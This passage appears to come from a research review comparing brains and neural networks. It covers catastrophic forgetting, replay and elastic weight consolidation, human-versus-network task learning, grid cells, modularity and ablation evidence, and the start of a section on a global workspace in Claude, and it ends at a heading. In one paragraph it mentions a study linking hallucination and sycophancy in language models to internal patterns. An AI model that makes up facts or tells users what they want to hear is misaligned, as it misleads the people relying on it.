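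They illustrated the theory with a network that had learned facts about birds and fish and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin with the old examples made learning slower but did little damage.

The theory assumes that one system can't easily be good at both jobs, and French's review supports this. His early remedy changed backpropagation so that only a few hidden units were strongly active for each pattern. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns, but the sparse codes made networks worse at generalising.

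In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later experiments found that interrupting the brief bursts of activity in which this happens makes rats learn mazes more slowly. That is good evidence that the reactivation helps memory, though it doesn't show that reactivation helps by protecting old knowledge from new. The theory has trouble explaining the rats that had to relearn the 40-second interval, since rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex. Perhaps the timing of meals depends on other parts of the brain.

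### Replay and protected weights

Engineers have borrowed replay by storing old examples and mixing them into later training. In the two-weight unit, training alternately on A and B leads to (1, −2), the only pair of weights that produces the correct output for both.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took a different idea from neuroscience, that the brain makes synapses which matter for an old skill harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, stores no examples. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

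L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. In skill A the second input is 0, so only the first weight matters, which gives F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. The penalty then holds w₁ at 1 but lets w₂ move to −2, and the unit keeps both skills. The method estimates each weight's importance separately, so it can do worse when an old skill depends on several weights balancing one another.

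The success of these methods is weak evidence about brains. It shows that replay or protected weights would be enough to reduce forgetting, but a brain could instead use different cells for different tasks. Experiments on synapses are more informative. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) taught mice to balance on a rotating rod, then used light to shrink the synaptic contacts that had recently grown, and the mice lost much of the skill. Those synapses evidently stored it, but nobody has shown that a synapse also stores anything like Fᵢ.

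### New facts in language models

Large language models still forget when engineers train them further. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71 per cent with a common method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by 11 per cent with their own method, which gives the model a large bank of memory slots and changes only those that the new facts use unusually heavily. The method relies on a principle close to French's, that new and old information interfere less when they share fewer parts.

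Some forgetting is easy to reverse. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a model appeared to have lost an ability but recovered it with a little more training. This closely resembles the quick relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in far smaller networks.

How the model learns also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared training on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. When both methods taught the new task equally well, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task shifted from those it gave before training.

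*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that moves information from the context into the weights. A model with a worked example in its context acts as the teacher for a copy of itself without the example. This caused much less forgetting than training the model to imitate the examples directly. In complementary learning systems theory, replay helps transfer memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, and this method may be the closest thing language models have to that transfer. Rao and colleagues propose going further, with a model that selects and stores surprising episodes, then trains on new combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase. They report no test of this design.

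### The same lessons for people and networks

Two studies with the same senior researcher, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford, gave people and networks the same sequence of tasks, but their headline findings are opposite.

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had about 200 people decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. A tree's growth depended on how leafy it was in one garden and how branchy it was in the other. Participants had to learn this from rewards over 400 trials. One group spent 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other, while another saw the gardens in random order. A third group switched gardens every 20 trials, and a fourth every 2. Everyone then took a test on new trees, with the gardens mixed and no feedback. The group that had switched only once did best, even on trials where the garden had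 just changed.

Convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. They soon reached top performance on both tasks when the gardens were mixed, but their accuracy fell to chance after each switch when they trained in long blocks.

However, the people had seen trees before, while the networks started from random weights. People who sorted trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment gained most from blocked training. When the researchers rotated the rules so that each depended on a hard-to-describe blend of the two features, the order of training made no difference to people's accuracy. A network forgot less if it first learned the structure of tree pictures without labels. But *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) notes that this network still did not benefit from blocked training.

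Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, later reproduced the human pattern by making two additions to a network. The signal for the current task faded slowly, so rapid switching blurred the tasks together, and a simple learning rule let each task activate its own hidden units. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests another explanation. People tend to benefit from blocks when short rules govern a task, and from mixing when they don't. Networks that can learn both from their context and by changing their weights show a similar split, and mixing helps them because learning in the weights is prone to forgetting. If that is right, the 2018 experiment compared people who could learn in both ways with networks that could learn only by changing their weights.

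Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, kept the order of the tasks fixed and varied how similar they were. Their 305 participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. The same rule linked every plant's summer and winter locations, such as a shift of 120 degrees clockwise. Participants then learned six new plants, whose rule was either the same or differed by 30 or 180 degrees, and finally returned to the first six. For each participant, the researchers gave a neural network the same plants in the same order.

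When the rules differed by 30 degrees, people and networks both started the second task fairly well, but afterwards they often applied the second rule to the old plants. When the rules differed by 180 degrees, both started the second task badly but mostly remembered the first rule. The networks used the same directions of activity for similar tasks, and directions at right angles to each other for opposite tasks.

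Of the 80 people with the 30-degree change who had learned the second task, 38 switched to the new rule for the old plants and 42 did not. The 38 had been better at starting the new task and at working out a winter location they had never seen, but worse at remembering where individual plants grew in summer. Holton and colleagues reproduced this split in networks by varying the size of the starting weights. Small weights led to compact representations built around the rule, while large weights led to separate representations of each plant. Networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate parts resembled the 42 less closely, possibly because these mechanisms need longer than a 35-minute session to help people. Starting weights have no direct counterpart in biology, and the study includes no brain recordings.

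The two studies' findings could both be true of one network. Flesch and colleagues measured how much blocked training harms each learner, while Holton and colleagues looked for what makes the harm larger or smaller. Holton's standard networks also forgot more than people did. After the 30-degree change, they used the new rule on the old plants essentially every time, whereas about half of the people kept the old rule. In Flesch's garden task, the same tree could need opposite answers, so the networks had to rely on the background to tell the tasks apart. But in Holton's plant task, every plant had its own input to the network, which left less for new learning to overwrite.

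*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports another experiment that supports the analogy. Both the human brain and a network showed interference when two tasks were similar but not identical.

### Attention and free recall

Researchers have also compared memory held in a network's context with human memory. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came later. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in induction heads, the transformer components that continue repeated sequences.

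They began with an established model of human recall, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model. It links each word to a slowly changing context t:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βtᵢᴵᴺ

Here tᵢᴵᴺ is what the current word contributes, β sets its strength, and ρ keeps the context at a constant length. If β is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, the current word has a weight of 0.70, the previous one about 0.50 and the one before that about 0.36. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts, and recalling one helps bring back the others. Ji-An and colleagues showed that these equations can be rewritten as a kind of induction head, in which one step finds where a word occurred before and the next uses that position to retrieve what came after.

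They then gave a small version of GPT-2 the same random sequence of words twice. During the repeat, attention in its induction heads was strongest near each word's earlier occurrence, and stronger after it than before, as in human recall. Ablating heads that fitted the recall model suggested that these heads help the network learn from its context.

The forward bias is limited evidence of a similarity to human memory, because induction heads are defined by their attention to the next word, whereas people show the bias without being asked to keep the order. The spread of attention to other neighbours is better evidence, since predicting an exact repeat doesn't require it. Both comparisons are with human behaviour and a model of it, not with recordings from the hippocampus.

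Rao and colleagues also mention that language models use information from the middle of a long context less reliably than information elsewhere. People recalling a list do worst on the middle too. Without a test of the causes, this similarity may be only superficial.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, compared the mathematics more directly. Suppose an animal has met a cat at a place with the code (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), and now stands at (0.9, 0.1). A standard way to retrieve a memory multiplies the current code by each stored code, entry by entry, and adds the products, which gives the cat a weight of 0.9 and the dog 0.1. Attention computes the same weights, then applies a function called softmax, which exaggerates their differences and makes them add up to 1. If the weights are first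 multiplied by 5, a typical setting, the cat gets 0.98 and the dog 0.02.

Whittington and colleagues showed that one step of retrieval in their earlier model of the hippocampus is the same calculation as attention, apart from softmax and some constants. They also changed a transformer so that it matched memories only by place and updated its code for place after every movement. They trained it to predict what came next on walks through many small worlds. To do so in a new world, it had to learn that going north, east, south and west leads back to the start.

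The transformer's codes for place came to resemble grid cells, which are found near the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues say they call transformers and the hippocampus closely related because of the mathematical link to existing models of the hippocampus, not because of this resemblance. That link is only as good as those models. The history of grid cells in other networks shows why it was sensible not to rely on the resemblance.

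### Grid cells on demand

In 2005, Hafting and colleagues found grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the rat is at any of a set of regularly spaced points on the floor. The points form a hexagonal pattern, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb, and their spacing differs between groups of grid cells. Many neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

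In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to do path integration and reported units with grid-like activity. In one layer of DeepMind's network, about a quarter of the units were grid-like. Nobody had built the pattern in directly, so the results seemed to show that brains have grid cells because any system that learns to navigate would develop them.

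Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track their position, but only about a tenth developed even one unit that might count as a grid cell.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Grids did not appear if it gave two coordinates or if its outputs imitated simple place cells, each active around one spot. The networks that reliably produced hexagonal grids had outputs with a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. This shape favours patterns with one particular spacing, and three waves with equal spacing, at 60-degree angles to one another, add up to a hexagonal grid. The designers therefore set the grid's spacing when they chose the width of the peak and ring, and each network had only one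 spacing, whereas rats have several. The grids disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs more like real place cells, which vary in width and can respond in more than one place.

Training settings can also affect the shape of the grids. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found hexagonal grids only with small learning steps and a strict limit on sudden changes, while faster learning produced square grids. It also found grid cells in a network that navigated by sight and had no memory, so they aren't specific to path integration.

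Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that hexagons emerge under exactly the conditions their earlier theory predicts. They have a point, because a result that depends on known conditions isn't simply fragile. But they also accept that those conditions are necessary. The dispute is about whether the brain meets them, which training more networks can't settle.

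Fiete's group itself produced grids with several spacings in 2023, by training networks on goals taken from theories of what makes a good code for position. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that learning an efficient code for position that also supports path integration is enough to produce grid cells. Efficiency alone gives hexagons whose axes point in different directions, and path integration aligns the axes. The review also notes that hand-built models of path integration use cells that respond to both grid position and direction, and that no one has reported this mechanism in a trained network.

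This claim is more modest than the one from 2018. Networks develop grid cells when trained with a particular set of goals, not from navigation training alone, and researchers chose those goals knowing what they hoped to find. By contrast, researchers described high-low frequency detectors in a network before anyone looked for them in mice.

### Status of the comparisons

The evidence shows that standard networks forget far more of their old tasks than people do when they learn tasks one after another. It also supports a narrower similarity in behaviour. In both people and networks, learning a similar task helps at first and then interferes with the old one. This similarity was found in short laboratory tasks and simple networks.

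The analogy that compares a language model's weights to the neocortex and its context to the hippocampus fails for lasting memory. Complementary learning systems theory depends on transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex, but in ordinary use nothing passes from a model's context into its weights. The analogy works better for retrieval. The mathematics of attention closely resembles that of models of the hippocampus and of human recall, though whether attention resembles the hippocampus itself is largely untested.

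Brains replay past activity, and replay reduces forgetting in networks, which supports the comparison at a coarse level. No one has tested whether brains protect synapses by anything like the rule in elastic weight consolidation. The evidence on grid cells is mixed. Hexagonal patterns appear in trained networks, but only under conditions the designers supply, and without the mechanism used in neuroscientists' models.

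## Are trained networks divided into functional parts?

Comparing a model's weights to the neocortex and its context to the hippocampus assumes that each system has parts with their own jobs. A part of a trained network can be defined by its wiring, as a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest, or by its responses, as a group of units that are active mainly for one kind of input, such as faces. The strictest definition is a module, a group of units that carries out one function and can fail while other groups keep working.

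Evidence that a network is divided into parts in one sense doesn't show that it is divided in the others. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) experimented with small networks whose wiring they could control precisely, and found that dividing the wiring into groups does not in general make the groups specialise. The groups specialised only when the features of the environment were separable, and mostly when the network's resources were tight. Units selective for faces can appear even in networks with random weights (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*), so selectivity alone doesn't show that training has produced a part for recognising faces.

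### Why one ablation is not enough

Removing set A of a network's units might ruin arithmetic and spare spelling only because arithmetic is the more fragile skill, as in the earlier example. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers. The last two rows show alternative outcomes of removing set B, a different set of the same size.

| Network | Arithmetic | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
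| Intact | 90 | 95 |
| Without set A | 40 | 93 |
| Without set B, if arithmetic is merely fragile | 42 | 92 |
| Without set B, if the skills have separate parts | 88 | 50 |

The result for set A is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A difference in fragility can't explain the last row, because arithmetic would have to be more fragile than spelling when A is missing and less fragile when B is missing. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

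A double dissociation can occur without a sharp border between parts. Suppose 1,000 units form a row, from those that help only with arithmetic to those that help only with spelling, with every mixture in between. Removing the 200 units at the arithmetic end would mainly harm arithmetic, and removing the 200 at the spelling end would mainly harm spelling, although nothing divides the row in two. To show that a network is divided, an experimenter also has to measure how many units the two skills share.

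### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for parts using only the weights. They treated each network as a web of units, took the size of a weight (ignoring its sign) as the strength of a link, and had an algorithm divide the units into groups, usually 12. They scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of links leaving group i) / (weight of all link ends in group i)

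Suppose a network splits into two groups, and the links between them have a total weight of 4. The links inside the first group have a total weight of 8, which is counted twice because both ends of each link lie in the group, so the group's fraction is 4 / (16 + 4) = 0.2. The links inside the second group have a total weight of 3, so its fraction is 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.4. The n-cut is the sum of the two fractions, 0.6, and a lower value means a cleaner division.

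A few very large weights can lower the n-cut by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer many times and checked whether the trained network divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies.

The results depended on the network and its training. Simple fully connected networks that recognised digits or clothing often divided more cleanly than their shuffled copies, especially after training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Most versions of a larger convolutional network trained on small photographs did not, unless training combined dropout with pruning, which removes most of the weights. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet all divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), only one of ten networks trained on small photographs divided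 more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five divided less cleanly than all of theirs.

Beating shuffled copies is weak evidence that the groups are well separated, because a network can have a slightly lower n-cut than every copy and still have heavily connected groups. Before training, the fully connected networks had n-cuts of about 10.3, which means that an average group sent 86 per cent (10.3 / 12) of its connection weight outside the group. Training usually lowered this figure.

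Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum, a task in which each half of the picture could be processed separately. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. This fits the idea that groups form where a task has independent parts. But training on a simple mixture of two datasets gave ambiguous results, and the n-cut doesn't measure what any group does.

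### Faces and objects

People have areas of visual cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a division would arise in a network with nothing built in for faces. They first trained networks of one design on either faces or objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, the face-trained network was worse at objects than the object-trained one, and vice versa, so good features for one task are evidently not the best features for the other.

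The researchers then trained a single network to recognize both faces and objects. Removing the filters (sets of units that share weights) that mattered most for faces hurt face recognition more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the opposite. This pattern is called a double dissociation. The division increased deeper in the network. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages use general visual machinery and the final ones rely on components dedicated to faces.

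The abstract of a talk on the work, listed by World Wide, reports less separation for tasks such as recognising food or cars, for which the human brain apparently has no special area. This makes the parallel with the brain considerably more convincing, because if any two tasks would separate, we could learn little about faces from the result.

Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows that optimisation is enough to produce the division in a convolutional network. As with the kitten's critical period, the division in the brain could still have another cause, such as an inherited bias towards looking at faces.

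### Units that prefer sentences

Damage confined to the brain's language areas can severely impair language while leaving arithmetic, general reasoning and the understanding of other people's thoughts largely intact. Neuroscientists find these areas in a healthy person with a "localiser", a short test that compares the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of non-words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines command of a language's rules by the computations that take place in these areas.

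In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave the same test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then ranked its units by how much more active each was for sentences than for non-words. Each unit is one of the numbers that a transformer block outputs. A Llama model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block has 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,300.

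The researchers then removed the top units from ten models and compared the effect with removing the same number of random units. Removing the top 0.125 per cent, about 160 units in the Llama model, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. When they removed the top 1 per cent from one model and asked it to continue "The quick brown fox", it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units removed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. The selected units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code, as the brain's language areas do.

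Other studies have found finer divisions within language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement (as between subject and verb) share units. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for units in Llama 3 that matter for predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. When the model was about to produce a verb, disabling the key units changed the word class in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random units. The key units were spread over all 32 layers.

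The localisers for other abilities worked less reliably. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in demanding reasoning by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. They looked for units involved in thinking about other minds by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing the chosen units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for thinking about other minds.

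*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) repeated the search in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, and added a tougher control, which was to remove the units that were least active during the localiser. This sometimes reduced performance more than removing the most active units. Removing units picked by the mathematics localiser also often impaired reasoning about other minds more than removing units picked by the localiser meant for it. For these abilities, a unit's strong response to the localiser is not reliable evidence that the ability depends on that unit.

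Even for language, the comparison with random units establishes only half of a dissociation, because it doesn't show that other abilities survive the damage. Martin Schrimpf, the senior researcher, compared the damaged models to stroke patients and suggested that a model could probably still do everything else well, but added "we didn't test this" (Peterse, 2025, writing for Schrimpf's university, EPFL). The paper, however, points out that a language model receives every task as text, so a model that can no longer understand sentences can't do arithmetic word problems either.

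### Four kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a systematic double dissociation in language models. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that rely on different networks of areas in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

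Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers (the ones that process each piece of text separately), the researchers estimated

importance = (activity on version 1 − activity on version 2) × effect of that activity on the answer

If a neuron's activity is 3 for "The keys" and 1 for "The key", and each extra point of activity raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4, its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron whose activity differs between the two phrases but doesn't affect that preference has an importance of zero.

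For each task, Han, Andreas and colleagues selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons. They then ran the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activity with what it would have been for the other version of the problem. Silencing the neurons instead gave similar results.

| Neurons chosen for a task in | Average loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain (%) | Average loss in other domains (%) |
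|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Each domain's neurons mattered most to that domain's own tasks, so fragility can't explain the pattern. Shared vocabulary also seems unlikely to explain it, although social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. GPT-2 represents such words too, but it couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated only language from everything else. Direct controls for prompt similarity also gave evidence against the vocabulary explanation.

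The parts are less self-contained than the word "modular" implies. For two tasks in the same domain, the neurons on both lists made up an average of 12.9 per cent of the neurons on either list, or about 229 shared neurons for two lists of 1,000. For tasks in different domains, the overlap was 3.0 per cent, or about 58 neurons, compared with about one for lists drawn at random. Most of a task's important neurons are therefore not shared across its domain, and a noticeable minority also serve other domains.

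The method also favours neurons close to the output, because it measures activity just before the answer. Arithmetic tasks may share neurons that produce numbers as well as neurons that calculate. Many of the neurons chosen for language probably help to select word forms, such as "stand" or "stands". That would explain why the damaged models could still reason while making grammatical mistakes, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' models produced gibberish. It also means the experiment doesn't reproduce the patient who can't understand a sentence but can still do sums. Finally, many of the 46 tasks have not been tested with brain scans, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

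### Damaged models and stroke patients

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a damaged model directly with patients. Their database covered 410 people with lasting language problems after a stroke, of whom 214 had usable data for naming pictures and 184 for completing sentences. The researchers sorted mistakes into types, such as saying "goat" for a sheep (an error of meaning) or "sheeb" (an error of sound). They fitted regressions that predict damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors. In the best-predicted region, the regression explained 26 per cent of the variation in damage between patients.

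The researchers next added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a model with 13 billion weights and gave it the same tests. They used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from each resulting mix of errors. They then compared each predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the lesions of random groups of five patients. The predicted lesion was closer to that of the matched patients in 67.1 per cent of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 sentence conditions, where chance would give about half. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

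This is weak evidence about the model's parts, because both sides of the comparison depend only on the mix of errors. The regressions predict a lesion from that mix, and the patients are chosen by matching it. A program that drew human-looking mixes of errors at random, without a language model, might pass nearly as well. The paper's tiny p-values don't strengthen the evidence, since the thousands of conditions all come from one model and the same patients. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the match doesn't show how the model is organised internally, and that an apparent division between errors of meaning and errors of sound may come from the patient data used to fit the regressions. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

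The raw errors are more informative about the model. Errors of meaning were most common when the noise hit roughly layers 8 to 20 of the 40, which suggests some specialization by depth. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, probably because the model works with words and pieces of words and doesn't assemble sounds. The researchers propose running the comparison in reverse to see whether patients with different problems consistently match damage to different layers. That would be a much better test of whether the model has corresponding parts.

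### A map with 270 parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), Sun, Lu and colleagues tried to map a whole model instead of starting with known abilities. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then grouped features that responded to the same tasks into "parcels", a term from brain mapping. They tried from 10 to 300 parcels, and 270 scored best on a mix of criteria.

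An algorithm of this kind returns groups even if the model has none, so the later tests matter more than the map. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike than texts for different parcels (average similarity 0.638 against 0.433), though grouping features by the tasks that activate them would produce some of this similarity anyway. Parcels in three models matched one another better than random groups did. Most relevant here, suppressing the parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The report also links failures such as hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to different patterns of disturbance across the parcels.

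These results support the idea of functional parts in a loose sense, as groups of features that contribute more to some abilities than to others. A parcel can be spread across the network, and one that detects contradictions draws on features from seven layers. Sun and colleagues also arranged the abilities in four levels, from perception to application, but they took this scheme from a theory of education, so the neat arrangement is only partly a finding about the models. Most of the analyses used a single model with 2 billion weights.

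### Overlap, repair and distance

Because of superposition, one unit can help represent many unrelated features, and removing it damages all of them. Two functions could also use the same units but different directions of activity. Ablating units would then show no separation, even though the functions never interfere with each other. Studying features instead of units, as Sun and colleagues did, reduces this problem but makes the result depend on how well the autoencoder has found them.

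Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. An ability that survives may have relied on the removed units before the ablation. A small loss is therefore poor evidence that a network wasn't using those units, although a large loss is good evidence that it was. A double dissociation needs both results, because each ablation must impair one ability and largely spare the other.

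The brain's division into parts may have causes that don't apply to software, such as the need to keep nerve fibres short. Units within an ordinary network layer have no positions, so reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the network does. Filan and colleagues used pruning partly because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things, and their mixed results without pruning fit that idea. Saving energy is another possible cause, since a brain uses less energy when it activates only a few cells for each task. But the models that Han, Andreas and colleagues studied were under no pressure to save energy and still specialised. The researchers suggest that specialisation keeps different computations from interfering with each other and protects old skills while a network learns new ones. This is plausible given how badly networks forget,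 but they didn't test it by varying the amount of interference.

Finding a part of a network differs from finding a part of a brain because there is no physical distance between a network's units. A stroke usually damages a continuous region of the brain, and a surgeon removes one. In a network, the units for one ability are scattered over many layers, and which units a researcher lists depends on the tasks and cut-off they chose.

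### Parts of the brain are in dispute too

Neuroscientists disagree about how sharply the brain is divided. Saki Norouzi and colleagues describe how researchers first saw each region as having its own function, then stressed interactions between regions, and later tried to combine the two views. Béna and Goodman note that recent evidence casts doubt on how modular the brain is, in both its wiring and its functions.

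The face area is one of the best-known cases of localisation. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks trained only to predict the activity of particular visual areas. The network fitted to the face area was better at telling faces apart than those fitted to other areas, which supports specialisation. But this network was still selective for faces when its training images contained none. The face area may therefore respond to general visual patterns that faces happen to have, rather than having mechanisms specific to faces.

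A brain function may not need its usual location either. Han, Andreas and colleagues point out that some people process language mainly on the right side of the brain with no apparent disadvantage. People who lose a hemisphere to surgery early in life can also develop nearly normal abilities. Arguments that assume brains have fixed, separable parts are therefore based on a doubtful description of the brain.

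### Status for each sense of "part"

The evidence that a trained network's wiring is divided into parts is mixed. Large image classifiers are more clustered than their shuffled copies, but many smaller networks aren't, and the result depends heavily on pruning and dropout. This work includes no comparable measurement of a large language model's wiring.

Units' responses support the idea of a functional part for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the same short test on every model they examined and found units that respond selectively to sentences in each one. Similar tests for general reasoning and for reasoning about other minds gave inconsistent results.

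The evidence supports a graded version of the claim that trained networks have parts that can fail separately. Vision networks show a double dissociation between faces and objects, and large language models show one between four kinds of task. Results for the reasoning domains contradict the strict version, in which each ability has its own units and nothing else depends on them, because the important neurons overlap and damaging those for one domain also impairs others. Whether a language model's divisions match the brain's is largely untested, because the stroke comparison measures errors and many of the 46 tasks have never been used in a brain scanner.

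## Do language models have a global workspace?

The specialised parts of a brain or a network need some way to share their results. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an account of how the brain does this. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache summarise the theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's language model Claude. In their summary, many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, run at the same time and largely separately. A limited store, the workspace, holds a small selection of their results and broadcasts it to all the processes. Because these include the processes that produce speech, people can report what is in the workspace.

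Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neural version of the theory, in which cells with long fibres do the broadcasting. They look for two signatures of it. The first is ignition, in which activity suddenly grows and spreads about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person notices. The response to an unnoticed stimulus soon dies away. The second is limited capacity, which explains how someone absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume.

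The theory is about access to information, and access may differ from felt experience. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block called information "access conscious" if it is available for reasoning and for controlling action, including speech. A state is "phenomenally conscious" if it feels like something to be in it, as pain does. Some researchers think these are the same thing, but only access has a definition that experimenters can test directly in a network. A test for a workspace has to look for several properties:

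- Report: the system can put the contents into words.
- Control: an instruction can bring a concept into the store or keep it out.
- Reasoning: intermediate steps pass through the store.
- Flexible use: many different processes can use the same item.
- Selectivity: routine processing goes on without the store.
- Structure: the store has limited capacity, and its contents reach much of the system.

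### What the Jacobian lens computes

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for these properties in several versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started with report, searching for patterns of activity that make the model likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

For every token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

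J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction, called a Jacobian, measures how much a small change in the first list changes the second. The average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by J_ℓ, rescaling the result, and then multiplying by W gives every token a score. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the tokens with the highest scores.

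Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose that more activity in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in a text about webs, 2 in one about phobias and 1 in one about barns, an average of 2. More activity in another direction raises the score by 6 in the first text but lowers it by 3 in each of the others, an average of zero. The lens therefore associates "spider" with only the first direction.

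The method yields one direction per token. This gives more directions than there are numbers in the list, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the patterns formed by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

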